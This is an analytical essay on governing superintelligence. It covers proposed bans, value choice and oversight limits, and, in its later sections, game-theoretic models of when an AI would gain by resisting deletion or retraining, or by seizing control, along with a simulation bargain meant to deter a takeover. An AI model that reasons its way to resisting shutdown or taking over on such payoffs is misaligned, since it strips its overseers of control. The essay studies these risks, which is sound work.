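Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, make the strongest case for a worldwide ban in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Developers adjust billions of numbers until a modern AI performs well, rather than writing its goals, and many different goals could lead to the same performance. Success in training is therefore weak evidence of what an AI would do once it was powerful enough to have new options. Engineers usually learn from their failures, but nobody would survive a failure with superintelligence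 to try again. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that everyone would die no matter who built a superintelligence with anything like today's methods.

A government that accepted this argument would see no benefit in winning the race. In Tan's model, a country that thought its own AI had no chance of being safe would rather let its rival go first, and two such countries would both hold back.

In November 2025 MIRI published a draft agreement for a coalition led by the United States and China. The agreement would ban training runs that used more than 10²⁴ calculations, about a twentieth of what Epoch AI estimates GPT-4 needed, and monitor runs above 10²². Anyone owning more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips would have to keep them where inspectors could check their use. These limits would be easier to enforce because only a few companies can make advanced chips and large data centres are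 hard to hide.

A limit on computing power becomes weaker as methods improve. If researchers cut the computing needed for a given result to a third every year, after five years 10²⁴ calculations would achieve what takes 2.4 × 10²⁶ today. The latter figure is more than ten times the estimate for GPT-4. MIRI's draft therefore also bans research that would undermine the limits. Inspectors would find this ban much harder to enforce than the limits, since a few people can improve an algorithm without a large building.

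Critics of a ban say each state has a reason to cheat or refuse to join. Roussel and colleagues cite the American Enterprise Institute, which pointed out that soon after the *Statement on Superintelligence* appeared, the head of the Chinese company Alibaba announced a superintelligence plan with more than $53 billion of investment. China's *Global Times*, in turn, described Amodei's September plan as an attempt to preserve American dominance and hold back Chinese AI, as quoted in Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. Keeping chips from China may give American companies room to slow down, but it makes China less likely to believe that a joint slowdown is fair.

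Others think a ban would be undesirable even if it worked. It would delay medical advances, and its enforcers would need intrusive powers and might have to threaten force against a country that refused inspection. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that enforcement could mean destroying an illegal data centre, and a mistaken accusation could then start a war.

The medical harm from delay is easier to estimate. About 60 million people die each year. If a superintelligence would have prevented half of those deaths, delaying it by a year would mean 30 million more people die. The delay would still save lives on average if it lowered the chance of a takeover that killed all 8 billion people by more than about 0.4 percentage points. Someone who expects extra time to make AI even slightly safer should therefore accept the delay, unless they think it would also help a more reckless developer to win.

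Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable because authoritarian states might build AI first, AI's benefits are great, and he believes companies can build it safely. As thezvi points out, the first reason applies only to a pause that China doesn't join. He wants Amodei to say whether he would support one that included everybody. If Amodei would still refuse, his case depends on his confidence that developers can build a superintelligence safely, which Yudkowsky and Soares deny.

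### Deciding what the AI should value

Choosing an AI's values requires fewer people to cooperate than delaying it does. In principle, the people building the first superintelligence could choose its values alone, but they would need to know what goals to give it and how to make it keep them. Even a fair worldwide vote on those goals would be useless if training produced different ones, and a careful company's choice would not matter if a careless company finished first.

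Pooling people's values also differs from pooling their estimates, because there is no correct answer around which errors can cancel. Suppose three equal groups are deciding whether an AI should put safety, freedom or equality first. The first group ranks them safety, freedom, equality; the second ranks them freedom, equality, safety; and the third ranks them equality, safety, freedom. Two thirds of the people then prefer safety to freedom, freedom to equality, and equality to safety, so whichever value is put first, a majority prefers another. Condorcet discovered this problem too, and adding more voters doesn't solve it.

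Yudkowsky suggested in 2004 that an AI should pursue people's "coherent extrapolated volition". In his example, Fred must choose between two boxes and asks for box A because he wrongly believes it contains a diamond. Someone who wanted to help him would give him box B, where the diamond is, because he would have asked for that box if he had known more. Yudkowsky proposed that an AI estimate what every living person would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wished to be and had grown up further together. It would act only where those wishes agreed. A few people's strong objections would count for more than a few people's strong wishes, so that the AI wouldn't force everyone into a future that only some wanted.

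Yudkowsky included everyone partly so that nobody would have a reason to fight over who controlled the AI. But the proposal doesn't say how to build such a system, and better-informed people might still disagree. Somebody also has to decide in advance whether future generations or animals count, because the extrapolation can't settle whose wishes to extrapolate. He later recommended against attempting the proposal with the first powerful AI, because it would be too hard to get right on the first try.

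Companies have tried a more modest version with today's models. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project asked about 1,000 American adults what rules an AI should follow. Participants used Polis, one of the tools from Taiwan that Weyl praises in the Harvard Gazette's *Rethinking — and reframing — superintelligence*. They suggested 1,127 rules and cast 38,252 votes. Anthropic kept the rules with broad support and left out divisive ones, such as whether an AI should put the common good above individual rights.

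About half of the resulting document overlapped with the rules Anthropic had written. The public's version emphasized objectivity and accessibility more. Anthropic then trained one small model on each set of rules. The two did equally well on tests of knowledge and mathematics, but the model trained on the public's rules showed less social bias in all nine categories tested. In 2025, OpenAI asked more than 1,000 people around the world to judge how its models should behave. Most of their judgments matched its existing rules, and OpenAI changed some of the rules where they didn't.

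These trials show that companies can collect public preferences and use them in training without making a model less useful, but they don't show that a superintelligence would keep the resulting values. In both trials, the company chose the questions and decided which answers to use.

A more capable AI can replace human forecasters, because events will show whose forecasts were right, but it can't replace people as the source of their own values. It might predict a public vote better than any poll, but the prediction would be correct only if it matched what people wanted. A persuasive AI could also make its prediction come true by changing what they wanted. This is a reason for people who hope to guide an AI by their values to record them before it has much influence over public opinion.

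### Keeping powers in human hands

People may be wrong about both timing and values, so they also need ways to correct their mistakes, such as the power to switch a system off or refuse to train its successor.

OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published hours after Amodei's November essay, argues that society should limit how much more capable than people a superintelligence can become, though the limit could rise as safety methods and human abilities improved. According to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), the company believes that even a perfectly aligned AI could escape human control. This is a good reason not to rely on an AI's values alone, because people who can't understand what an AI is doing can't discover that they were wrong to trust it.

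To enforce such a limit, people need to measure capability. OpenAI suggests combining other tests with perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. A model that typically gives the correct next word a one-in-ten chance has a perplexity of about 10, and better models have lower scores. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, admits perplexity is hard to compare between companies and misses gains from step-by-step reasoning. A company could therefore respect a perplexity limit while making its models much more capable by letting them reason for longer. The proposal also leaves open where the first limit should be, who would check it and what would happen to a company that broke it.

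Amodei's embedded evaluators would help with the checking, as supervisors who work inside banks do. But thezvi says that companies haven't given evaluators the full access they promised, partly to protect trade secrets. He also worries that a company determined to get around the rules could write a risk report that satisfied the law but revealed little.

Many groups have to cooperate to keep these powers, because competition pushes both armies and companies to let AI decide faster. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that, according to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, Trump and Xi agreed in November that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. No written statement from the talks included this agreement.

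Even a written rule requiring human approval could lose its effect without anyone breaking it, if the people giving approval lack the time or knowledge to judge each decision. An officer who has to review 300 targets in an hour has 12 seconds for each and will probably approve nearly all of them. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that commanders under pressure could come to rely on machine recommendations unless governments define which decisions humans must make.

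### Betting on policies

Governments would choose better among these measures if they could forecast the effects of each. The economist Robin Hanson designed a system of government called futarchy for this purpose. Citizens vote on national goals, and betting markets determine which policies would best achieve them.

In an example from LessWrong, officials will later measure national welfare, and traders can buy an asset whose value depends on the result. For each proposed policy, the government opens two markets for the asset, one where trades count only if the policy passes and one where they count only if it fails. Once the policy has passed or failed, the government cancels the trades in the market whose condition wasn't met and returns the money.

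Joan expects welfare to be 140 if the policy passes and 65 if it doesn't. Henry expects only 100 if it passes, so he sells her the asset for 130. She gains 10 if the policy passes and she is right, and she gets her 130 back if the policy fails. As more people trade, the price settles at 125 in the market conditional on the policy passing and 65 in the other. The first price is clearly higher, so the policy becomes law.

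Betting on a policy's results rewards people for revealing what they know and costs them money when they are wrong. But the prices show what traders expect to happen if the policy passes, which may differ from what it would cause. If a government would adopt an emergency AI law only after a terrible accident, the price for bets that assume the law passes would be low because of the accident, and people relying on the market might reject a law that would help.

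A possible takeover causes a worse problem because traders, like people who bet on doom, can't collect after one. Suppose welfare will be zero after a takeover and 100 otherwise, and the chance of a takeover is 20% without a pacing law. The law would cut that chance to 10% but reduce welfare without a takeover to 95, so it would raise average welfare from 80 to 85.5. Traders who care only about futures in which they can collect would still price the asset at 95 with the law and 100 without it, so futarchy would reject the law. Voters could avoid this by choosing an earlier measure of success, such as the number of serious AI incidents in the next two years, but they would then be relying on that measure to reflect the real danger.

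In *Futarchy Futurism*, Hanson says that futarchy is finally getting substantial trials, 25 years after he invented it. He expects it to work best for large decisions whose results people can see quickly and measure simply. A pacing law would be a large decision, but its most important result might take decades to appear. Hanson also thinks futarchy suits organisations poorly if they are so secretive that few people can learn enough to trade, and AI companies fit that description fairly well.

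### Is knowledge what people lack?

In *Collective Intelligence as Infrastructure for Reducing Broad Global Catastrophic Risks*, Yang and Sandberg (2023) favour improving the general ability of groups to think and act well. They compare it to a tightrope walker's pole, which helps keep the walker steady whichever way the wind blows. Better institutions could help with pandemics and nuclear war as well as AI, so the effort wouldn't be wasted if no superintelligence arrived.

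In experiments where small groups did many kinds of task, a single factor explained 43% of the differences in performance, much as general intelligence does for individuals. How members worked together mattered more than how able each one was. In another experiment, a committed minority of about 25% could change the habits of a whole group. Governments are much larger than these groups and have longer-running disputes, so the results may not apply to them.

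A sceptic could reply that people mostly know what they should do but have reasons not to do it. The writer Scott Alexander gives an example in *Meditations on Moloch* (2014). A thousand fish farms share a lake, and each would earn $1,000 a month in clean water. Each farm's waste costs every farm $1 a month, so if they all pollute, none makes a profit. If every farm uses a filter, which costs $300 a month, each earns $700. But a farmer who switches his filter off saves $300 and loses only $1 from his own pollution. Every farmer can foresee the result and still has a reason to switch off his filter, so a better forecast of the water quality would not change what they do.

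AI companies are in a similar position, as the July letter's signatories recognised. Yang and Sandberg think treating such problems purely as coordination failures is too narrow, because the usual models have a few players and fixed rules, while people can invent new ways of working together. The fish farmers could agree to fine anyone who switched off a filter. If inspectors always caught offenders, a fine of a little over $299 a month would deter them. If inspectors caught one in ten, the fine would have to be nearly $3,000, which is more than four months' profit, and some farmers couldn't pay it.

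The problems of knowledge and incentives are therefore linked. Knowing whose filter was off would let the farmers use a fine they could afford, whereas more evidence that the lake is dirty wouldn't help them. OpenAI complains that it is making major safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals follow similar standards. Outside evaluators could supply this knowledge, but it would change behaviour only if somebody acted on it.

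The effort to protect the ozone layer is an encouraging precedent. Yang and Sandberg credit a small group of atmospheric scientists with discovering and documenting the damage that international organisations later responded to. The 1987 Montreal Protocol then changed the incentives, partly by restricting trade in the harmful chemicals with countries that did not join. Replacing those chemicals was much easier than giving up superintelligence would be, because industry had substitutes and no country expected the chemicals to help it dominate the others.

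### Could only a superintelligence end such traps?

Alexander used the name Moloch, taken from a poem by Allen Ginsberg, for the process that makes competitors destroy things they all value. He gave several reasons why it hasn't destroyed everything. People sometimes have resources to spare, physical limits restrain even ruthless competitors, businesses and politicians have to please customers and voters, and governments can punish people who defect. He feared that technology would weaken most of these protections. Governments also compete with one another, so the same process occurs among them.

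He concluded that only something more powerful than all the competitors could end such traps for good, and that a superintelligence that shared human values could do it. On this view, human coordination is at best a temporary defence, and the most important thing people can do is make sure that the superintelligence shares human values.

People might only need to hold off one race among a few companies and countries for long enough to learn how to build an AI safely, and they have managed limited agreements of this kind before. The argument is plausible for the much larger aim of ending every trap permanently.

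Alexander's solution also depends on human coordination. The race to build a superintelligence is one of the traps he describes, and no friendly superintelligence exists yet to end it. Companies in that race have a reason to neglect the slow work of giving an AI good values, so people who hope for a friendly superintelligence first have to restrain the race themselves.

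## Could agreements made beforehand still count after the AI is in charge?

Agreements made beforehand could still count if the AI gained more by keeping them than by breaking them. Laws that let it trade may give it a reason to stay peaceful while people still have something to sell it or some chance of stopping it. An AI that has already taken control and needs nothing from people would need a more unusual reason to keep its agreements, such as suspecting that someone more powerful is testing it.

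### What could people sell to a superintelligence?

A stronger party can gain by trading with one that is worse at everything. Suppose that in an hour an AI can produce 1,000 units of research or repair ten undersea cables, while a person can produce one unit of research or repair one cable. For each repair, the AI gives up 100 units of research, while the person gives up only one. If the AI pays her the equivalent of 20 units for a repair, it gains 80 and she gains 19. Economists say that she has a comparative advantage in repairs because she gives up less research to make one, even though the AI is ten times faster.

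Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, argue that human work may stay valuable for much longer than many people expect, because the more valuable an AI's time becomes, the more it loses by spending that time on minor tasks. They also point to small cleaner fish, which swim safely into predators' mouths and eat the debris on the predators' teeth.

The parable of the bees makes a similar point about a stronger species sparing a useful weaker one. People could wipe out honeybees but look after them because bees pollinate crops. The bees don't need a treaty, or any way of enforcing one, as long as they remain useful.

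However, usefulness protects the weaker party only while its work is worth more to the stronger party than the resources needed to support it. The cable worker saves the AI 100 units of research per repair, but she needs food, land and energy. If the same land and energy could support computers that produced 150 units in the time she takes, the AI would do better to seize the land and energy and repair the cable itself. Farmers likewise kept far fewer horses once tractors could do the work more cheaply. Comparative advantage shows that two parties can gain by trading what they own, but not that the stronger one gains by letting the weaker one own anything.

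If property rights were secure, the AI would have to buy the land instead of taking it. People could write these rights into law beforehand, but the AI would still need a reason to obey.

### Why conflict is the default

Salib and Goldstein, a law professor and a philosopher, think today's law gives AI systems and people reasons to attack each other. A company owns its AI and may delete or retrain it. If the AI shares 40% of the company's goals, the company would rather replace it with one that shares 80%. The AI can't achieve its goals once it is replaced, so it has a reason to resist, and the government would take the company's side. Because a limited attack would invite retaliation, each side has a reason to disable the other permanently.

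They represent this with the following payoffs.

| | People attack | People leave the AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| AI attacks | 1,000 each | AI 5,000, people 0 |
| AI leaves people alone | AI 0, people 5,000 | 3,000 each |

This is the same prisoner's dilemma that the fishing countries faced, except that a successful attack leaves nobody to retaliate the following year. Whatever the other side does, each side does better by attacking, so both attack and get 1,000 each instead of 3,000.

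The numbers are only illustrative, but their order matters. It reflects the assumptions that striking first is better than defending and that war destroys much of what the two sides are fighting over.

Threatening to punish the AI wouldn't help, since it already expects people to delete it if they can. People could instead promise by law not to delete it, while still making it work mostly for them. In Salib and Goldstein's example, an AI that obeys under such a law gets 1,500 and people get 3,500. The AI then prefers obeying to war, which is worth 1,000 to it, and people prefer this arrangement to leaving the AI alone, which is worth 3,000 to them.

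This peace is fragile. Suppose a one-sided attack were worth only 3,999. People would have 3,999 to divide between themselves and an obedient AI. The AI would need more than 1,000 and people would want more than 3,000, so no division would satisfy both. The AI would also have good reason to doubt the promise, because everything it gained would come at people's expense and they could repeal the law. They would be especially tempted to repeal it if they expected the AI to become too strong to defeat later.

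### Trade as a reason for peace

Salib and Goldstein propose giving AI systems the rights to make contracts, own property and sue for harm, all of which corporations already have. A contract in which each side promised not to destroy the other would be worthless, because nobody would be left to sue. Smaller contracts could still work. For example, an AI might supply a cure for a cancer in return for computing power for its own projects. Both sides would gain from each deal, and an attack would end all future ones.

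Suppose trade adds 150 a year to each side's payoff for as long as there is peace. If both sides give each year 95% of the weight of the year before, the trade is worth 3,000. Peace is then worth 6,000 to each side, more than the 5,000 from a surprise attack. If they give each year only 90% of the weight, the trade is worth 1,500 and a surprise attack is still worth more than peace.

Even valuable trade doesn't rule out a war started out of fear, because a side that expects an attack gets 1,000 by fighting and nothing by holding back. When trade is worth 3,000, holding back is better only if the other side is more than 50% likely to hold back too. If trade were worth 10,000, a chance of just over 11% would be enough.

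Property would also give an AI something to lose, so courts could punish it with fines. But the AI could use its wealth to gain power. Grace listed a lack of property rights as one thing that might limit an AI's power, and this proposal would remove that limit. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge the danger but expect the incentive for peace to outweigh it.

Salib and Goldstein intend the proposal mainly for AI systems of moderate power, which would run a real risk by fighting people. If an AI were certain to win and would lose only 100 of the 6,000 at stake, attacking would be worth 5,900 to it. Trade with people would then have to be worth more than 2,900, compared with 2,000 in the original game, and people would probably have less to offer. Salib and Goldstein accept that an AI able to overpower humanity reliably might need nothing from people.

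Laws might still have some influence if several AI systems were in charge. Salib and Goldstein describe law as a Schelling point, a solution everyone settles on because they expect everyone else to. Twenty AI systems with different goals might keep the existing property laws because they all knew those laws and feared what would happen if anyone started seizing property. But the systems could also agree to respect only one another's property, which is closer to what Yudkowsky expects.

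### When would an AI gain by taking over?

Saklakov (2026), in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, calculates when an AI would be better off seizing control. In the model, an AI earns 1 in each period that it operates. People have a probability *p* of shutting it down in each period. The AI can remove this risk by taking over, which means forgoing one period's earnings and paying a one-off cost *C*. If γ is the weight it gives the next period relative to the current one, its options are worth:

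- 1/(1 − γ(1−*p*)) if it cooperates
- γ/(1−γ) − *C* if it takes over immediately

| Weight on next period (γ) | Chance of shutdown (*p*) | Value of cooperating | Value of taking over | Takeover pays if *C* is below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 1% | 50.25 | 99 − *C* | 48.75 |
| 0.9 | 10% | 5.26 | 9 − *C* | 3.74 |
| 0.5 | 50% | 1.33 | 1 − *C* | Never pays |

The patient AI in the first row would give up nearly 49 periods of earnings to escape a 1% risk of shutdown. The impatient one in the last row wouldn't take over even if doing so were free.

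Saklakov then lets people respond and finds that peace is stable only if the AI would be worse off fighting. If it would gain or break even, people who know this will try to shut it down first. The usual remedy would be to give the AI values that make it unwilling to harm people, but trade can have the same effect. If trade doubled the patient AI's earnings and a takeover would end that trade, cooperating would be worth 100.5, more than the 99 from a takeover without losses.

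A believable promise never to shut the AI down would also work, since cooperating would then be worth 100. This result is more hopeful than Salib and Goldstein's for protections alone, because Saklakov's AI wants only to keep running. It gains nothing by taking people's land or computers, which are a large part of what the AI can win in Salib and Goldstein's game.

The model is also pessimistic in assuming that a takeover attempt always succeeds. If a failed attempt led to shutdown, the patient AI would need a better than 51% chance of success to attempt even a takeover with no other downside. People who want the AI to honour an agreement therefore have a reason to preserve their ability to resist.

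They also have to know what the AI wants. Saklakov argues that working out whether a complex AI would gain by fighting may take an impractical amount of computation. People who overestimated the danger might attack an AI that would have kept the peace.

### The simulation bargain

In both models, people have no further moves after the AI wins. Matolcsi (2024), in *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, suggests that other people might still be able to influence it. The idea is that somewhere a human civilisation keeps control of its AI, spreads across much of its universe and uses a little of its wealth to help civilisations that failed. The argument has four steps:

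1. The successful civilisation simulates many societies that are about to build powerful AI. The simulations are so convincing that an AI that has only just taken over can't tell them from reality.
2. Observers watch what each simulated AI does. To pass the test, it must stop other dangerous AI systems from emerging, leave people free on Earth, and change its own code so that it will go on doing so for at least a billion years.
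3. An AI that passes receives ten planets in the real universe. The observers stop one that fails, and the best it can hope for is a computer to run on.
4. An AI that takes over in reality can't rule out that it is in one of these simulations. Sparing Earth loses it one planet if its world is real and gains it ten if its world is simulated. Once it has changed its code, it can still take the rest of the universe.

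Let *s* be the probability the AI gives to being in such a simulation. If it values every planet equally, it expects to gain 10*s* planets by sparing Earth and to lose 1 − *s*, so it should spare Earth if *s* is more than 1 in 11, or about 9%. An offer of 100 planets would lower the threshold to about 1%. If the AI thought the observers had only an even chance of keeping their word, the original offer would be worth five planets, and the threshold would rise to 1 in 6, or about 17%.

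The AI has to bind itself while it is still uncertain whether its world is a simulation. If it first became intelligent enough to tell and concluded that its world was real, it would no longer have a reason to give up Earth. An AI that starts investigating the question before changing its code therefore fails the test.

People could get more from an AI that cared only about its own survival. Under Matolcsi's proposal, such an AI would be guaranteed to survive if it handed power to a successor that served people and protected the original AI. It would have a 50% chance of survival if it merely spared people, and at most a 25% chance if it refused to cooperate.

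Matolcsi also gives several ways the bargain could fail. The AI might refuse to give up a real planet for a hypothetical reward, or imagine other simulators who wanted something else. It might kill billions of people during the takeover because speed mattered more to it than ten planets. Sparing Earth could also delay the AI's colonisation of space. He estimates a year's delay would lose the AI at most a hundred-millionth of the universe it could reach. That could still be far more than ten planets, so the reward would have to be larger.

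### Who would pay?

The bargain depends on a joint decision by the people who succeed. They would already be safe, and would give up ten of their own planets to save one in a world they might never see. Matolcsi accepts that this is a bad deal for someone who wants to maximise total happiness. He would make the trade anyway because he doesn't want his friends and their children to die. He thinks a willing minority could provide the planets, so a civilisation wouldn't have to agree unanimously, though it would have to let the minority go ahead.

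Philosophers call this kind of bargain acausal trade. The parties can't communicate or affect each other, but each acts on a prediction of what the other will do. It resembles an insurance scheme whose members agree to help one another before they know which of them will need help.

Some readers doubted that anyone alive today could commit future people to paying. One compared the promise to a child's vow to spend all his money on comic books if he ever became rich. Matolcsi replied that a child who promised a hundred-millionth of his future fortune would probably keep his word. The reader objected that rich people can easily spare a little money because each extra dollar does less for them, but people who valued every additional planet equally would find it harder to justify giving any up. Another reader advised promising only to think the matter over later, since bargaining this way might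 expose people to blackmail.

### How many civilisations succeed?

Nate Soares, who had criticised earlier versions of the idea, objected that successful civilisations might be too rare to provide for all the others. He framed the problem using the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, in which chance events split reality into branches. Someone who gives humanity a 20% chance of success may be unsure whether it succeeds in nearly all branches or fails in nearly all of them, rather than believing that it succeeds in 20% of them.

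The number of planets a successful civilisation has to offer depends on the ratio of failures to successes. If one civilisation in ten succeeds, there are nine failures for each success, so each successful civilisation has to give more than nine planets to make the bargain worthwhile for the AI systems that give up one each. If one in a billion succeeds, it has to give about a billion planets, which is still feasible because the figures from Ord that Matolcsi uses imply that about 15 billion galaxies are within reach. But if success required 75 coin tosses to all come up heads, each successful civilisation would have to give about 4 × 10²² planets, or some 2.5 trillion per galaxy. Soares thought it would then struggle to obtain even one star for the civilisations that failed.

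Running more simulations doesn't solve this. It makes an AI more likely to be in one, but it also leaves fewer planets for each reward. Matolcsi agreed that only the total reward should matter to an AI that maximises expected value, though he thinks some AI systems might give more weight to the chance of being in a simulation.

He also thought Soares far underestimated how many branches would succeed. Small accidents change who is born, who falls ill and which governments act, so some branches should go much better than others. He argued that if success were as rare as 75 heads in a row, Soares's own safety work would be almost pointless. Soares replied, much as Chrysippus had, that an outcome can be physically settled and still depend on what people do.

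Soares said that 75 tosses was the point at which the bargain would take too many resources, not his estimate of the odds. He accepted that fewer lucky events might be enough if they began fifty years ago, because they could change who existed. But the people who succeeded in those branches would then be different from us, with many more failed civilisations to rescue and less reason to choose ours.

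### Are there better uses for the planets?

Soares also suggested that a successful civilisation might do more good by keeping the planets, because one large flourishing civilisation could be worth more than two small ones. Matolcsi found this hard to reconcile with warnings that AI will kill everyone's children. He said that someone who wouldn't spend a billionth of humanity's future wealth on saving those children should admit that they care mainly about other things. Another reader pointed out that a successful civilisation could recreate Earth in its own universe, which might be easier than trading with distant AI systems to spare the original. That would produce more people living good lives, but it wouldn't keep the original people alive on their own planet.

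Soares also expected competition, since other AI systems or aliens might offer the victorious AI a better deal. He had earlier argued that rescuers would waste most of their payments because they couldn't tell which failed civilisations had really existed. He withdrew this argument after a private discussion about a possible bet, because rescuers could wait until they found a real species about to lose control of its AI and make their offer then.

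But Soares thought this made the simulation unnecessary. Instead of hiding and giving the AI two stars if it left people one, the rescuers could reveal themselves, buy the people from the AI for one star and give them a second star to live on. People would then rely on aliens to buy them, and Soares expected the aliens to act on their own wishes at least as much as on any bargain. Some might be kind, while others might want people for purposes that people would hate. He conceded, though, that his earlier arguments had understated the share who would act out of obligation.

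### Does the bargain change what people should do now?

Matolcsi doesn't treat the bargain as a reason to relax about a takeover. Even if it worked, billions of people might die while the AI gained power, and the survivors would keep Earth but lose nearly everything else humanity could have reached. He published the argument partly so that a future AI might read it and learn that some people intended to keep their side of the bargain.

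One reader doubted that such arguments could affect anyone's decisions today, because the bargain only multiplies the benefits of success. Civilisations that fail have nothing to offer in exchange, so someone who wants to rescue them should still start by trying to make success more common. If the share of civilisations that succeed rose from 10% to 20%, fewer would need rescuing, and the minimum each successful one had to give up would fall from nine planets to four.
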